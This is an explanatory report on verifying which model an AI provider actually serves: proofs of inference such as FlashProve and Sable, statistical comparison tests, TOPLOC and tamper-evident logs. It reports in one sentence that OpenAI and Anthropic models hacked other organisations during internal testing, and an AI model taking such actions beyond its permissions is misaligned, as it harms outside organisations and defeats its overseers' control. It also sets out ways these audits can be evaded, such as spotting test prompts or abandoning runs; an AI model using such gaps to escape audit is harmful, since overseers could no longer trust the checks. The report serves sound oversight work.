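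Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system of this kind built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider commits to its weights and then proves that a reply came from them. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Pogorelec, one H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes and had to be done only once for roughly 16 million requests.

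*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only previous system to prove the same model's output needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve's rate works out to about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, but generating the proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

#### What FlashProve leaves unproved

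*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper by a competitor, describes FlashProve's limits most clearly. It points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the model's random choice of tokens, and it would accept a reply that somebody had cut short.

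Both FlashProve and Sable also produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one companies normally serve. AI chips use rounded decimal arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result, but a proof requires exact whole numbers, so the developers convert the model to use them. FlashProve's converted model ranked a different next token first from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, and Sable's did so at 13.7%. One different token can change everything after it, so an honest provider that served the ordinary model might be unable to prove its own replies.

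Solberg's answer is to serve the converted model. Sable then proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. For Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open model with 32 billion parameters, a proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which cost about 6 cents at public prices. Depending on the length, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the converted model. However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so it suits auditors of open models better than a company such as OpenAI.

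Song leaves the ordinary model unchanged and checks random pieces of its computation, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, though, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every reply and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would make the proof require about 6.6 times as much computation. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so this approach is still far from working on the largest models.

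Providers could prove only a sample of their replies. If proving a whole reply took 72 times as much computing as producing it, proving one in a thousand would add about 7% to the provider's computing. If a provider swapped the model in 10% of its replies, an outsider who demanded proofs for 29 replies chosen at random would have a 95% chance of catching it. The outsider would have to choose after the replies were sent, because a provider that knew the choice in advance could use the right model for those 29. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, a 2025 study, similarly recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, sampling for heavy traffic, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

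People also have to trust the software. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's main guarantees. But the technical paper, the Lean version and the code that runs are separate, and Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise they match. Anthropic used Claude to help write the system and calls the result "intermediate progress". Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Meta's model, so Claude customers don't get such proofs from this release.

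#### Proofs about training

Other proofs concern how a provider trained its model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the provider publishes cryptographic commitments to its training data and weights, along with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. A copyright owner could then find out whether the data included a particular work without seeing the rest. A similar proof might one day test a provider's claim that it removed instructions for making pathogens from its training data.

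The 2024 demonstrations covered image classifiers and simple recommender systems. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes proofs of training for large language models. Leading models are far larger than the ones used in 2024 and train on vastly more data, so proving a leading model's entire training would be a much bigger task.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

Statistical tests are the cheapest of these tools and don't need the provider's help. An auditor sends the same prompts to a suspect interface and to a trusted copy of the model. Models answer partly at random, so replies can differ even when the models are the same. The auditor therefore tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

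In Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024), two answers count as similar if they often have the same token in the same position. The test then calculates a distance between the two sets:

distance = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the interface's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

If any two answers match at 30% of positions, whichever set they come from, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. If answers from the same set still match at 30% of positions but answers from different sets match at only 22%, the distance rises to 0.16. To check whether this could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the distance is at least that large.

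With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected compression or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) 77.4% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. The simulations covered models with up to 70 billion parameters.

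Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Each test cost less than $1. Eleven interfaces gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test had a 5% false-alarm rate, so chance would explain one or two of these. The other differences don't prove that the companies were dishonest, because a watermark or a software mistake would also trigger the test.

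Newer tests try to tolerate such legitimate differences. The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) met its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest interfaces tried. With a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents in fees, it could detect that a provider had swapped 10% of replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of the traffic goes to another model, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to identify the substitute from a list of candidates.

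The substitution these tests look for does happen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. On two benchmarks, one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that were statistically different from those of the official GPT-5.

#### Where the reference comes from

An auditor can download an open model's weights and run a reference copy. If the model is closed, the obvious reference is the provider's own interface, so a comparison with it can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest provider.

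An evaluator could get around this by saving a set of answers from the model it tested and comparing them with the public product's answers after launch. The prompts would have to be harmless, because the product's safeguards would alter how it responds to dangerous prompts. A provider that recognised the prompts could send them to the tested model while serving other users a different one, much as Volkswagen's cars detected official emissions tests and lowered their emissions. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a pass as a certificate of faithful service, because it applies only to the answers the auditor sampled.

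An evaluator that holds the model's weights can run a stronger check. *TOPLOC* has the provider store a compact record of the model's internal activations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which the evaluator compares with its own run of the model. In its developers' experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. But few providers would give their weights to an outsider for this purpose, so the method fits best where a public institute or an embedded evaluator already has them.

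### Logs that show tampering

Several of these tools produce records, and a record is useful only if nobody can rewrite it without being detected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If a company changes Monday's entry, the hashes for every later day change too, and anyone who saved Friday's hash will notice. Arranging the hashes in a tree lets someone use only about 20 hashes to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million, without disclosing the other entries.

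Such logs add very little to the time it takes to run a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a hash tree to commit to all the intermediate values in a model's computation, which took 5.8 milliseconds. An older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The hash-tree method is faster because the provider later reveals only a small part of the record for checking. That part includes some of the model's weights, which a company with a closed model may be unwilling to reveal.

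Logs are well suited to preventing selective reporting. If a provider had to log every test run before starting it, the provider couldn't fail nine times, pass once and report only the pass. A log of computing use, with its hashes stored outside the company, would also have helped an auditor check OpenAI's statement that it paused some of its training for two weeks.

But protecting a log's entries doesn't make them true, and a company can leave things out. The enclave audit also allows omissions, because the enclave publishes its statement only after the test has finished. A provider that controlled the machine might be able to cut the connection when it expected a bad score, then start again. If the enclave also had to log the start of each run, an abandoned run would leave an entry without a result, and the evaluator could ask what had happened.

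### What remains outside the proof

If these techniques work, a provider can prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. This makes the score harder to dispute, but it doesn't show that the test is a good measure of danger.

The weights are also only part of a product. Their hash stays the same when the provider rewrites the model's hidden instructions, gives it new tools or switches off a filter. Song's design commits the provider to its hidden instructions as well as its weights, but the first version excludes separate models that screen inputs or outputs. Many safeguards are models of this kind, so a provider could weaken them without invalidating the proof.

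The hardest thing to prove is that no other copy is in use. A proof attached to a reply sent to a customer covers only the model that wrote it, and the company may also be running an untested model for its own staff. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked other organisations in 2026 did so during internal testing, when there would have been no customer replies to attach a proof to.

Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. They would first need a complete list of those chips. If a company left one data centre off the list, regulators could not detect the omission from valid proofs for the others. They would need purchase records, electricity bills or an insider to find the missing data centre.
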